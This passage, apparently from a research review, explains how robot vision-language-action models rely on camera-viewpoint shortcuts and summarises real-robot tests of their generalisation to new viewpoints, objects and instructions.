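where H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

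Suppose two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no object positions, while u and v are independent within each. The viewpoint identifies which dataset an example comes from, which gives one bit of information about the position. The sum of the two entropies is 2 + C/2, where C is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both datasets. The measure therefore equals 4/(C + 4). With one viewpoint and one position per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With eight equally likely values of each factor per dataset, C is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

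More variety within each dataset makes the correlation a smaller share of the total, but the viewpoint still carries one full bit of information about the position, and only overlap between the datasets can change that. In simulated tests, more variety within each dataset still usually reduced the models' reliance on viewpoint. For one model, the benefit depended on the kind of variety. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, success on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

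They also ran the test on a real robot arm. They trained π₀ on one object seen from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B, then swapped the viewpoints. The model succeeded 20 per cent of the time and often carried out the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour.

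The third object helped even though the swapped combinations remained outside the support of the training data, where reweighting could not have helped. The result is similar to filling in the missing cells in the earlier table of goals and block positions. If the effects of viewpoint and object add up, seeing one object from both viewpoints reveals the effect of the viewpoint, which then determines both missing cells. A real network need not be additive, but it evidently learned something similar.

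Generating artificial images from the other viewpoint raised success to 55 per cent. These images supply the missing combinations directly, but the method depends on their quality. In another experiment, swapping objects between images reduced the wrong-task score on a real robot from 0.8 to 0.25, where 1 means complete reliance on the shortcut.

### Tests on real robots

Gao and colleagues ran their own tests on real robots, using four basic tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 55 variations that each changed one thing. Three VLAs attempted every basic task and variation five times, for 885 attempts in total. The models did poorly on most kinds of change. They generally did better on purely visual changes than on those that required different movements, but they also did poorly with a new camera viewpoint.

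More varied training data helped with only some changes. When Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA on a much larger collection of data from several kinds of robot, its success on combined visual and behavioural changes rose from 22 to 48 per cent. But it did not improve significantly in the three areas where it had been weakest: new viewpoints, objects with a different size or shape, and instructions that identify an object by its position relative to others.

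They also checked whether models that did well on one kind of change did well on related ones. The average correlation between results was 0.84 within the visual category, 0.87 for changes that were both semantic and behavioural, and −0.07 for purely semantic changes, about the same as the 0.02 between unrelated categories. Rewording a sentence and describing an object by its colour both change the instruction, but they seem to need different abilities. These correlations are rough because the main comparison included only three models.

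A second set of tests used two-armed robots and longer tasks, such as folding a dress, with 17 tasks and 68 variations in total. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model from Google DeepMind, made more progress on the tasks than π₀ and a policy without a large language model. For example, it could follow an instruction translated into another language, while the others failed almost entirely. These tests, too, introduced one kind of change at a time, so they do not show whether the model's advantage would hold under several changes at once.

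Both sets of experiments also kept the robot's body the same. A new body can change the camera image, the arm's starting pose and the right movements at once, so it combines several changes that LIBERO-Plus separates. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a later model, Parada (2026) says that transferring skills from one robot body to another is still "incredibly difficult".
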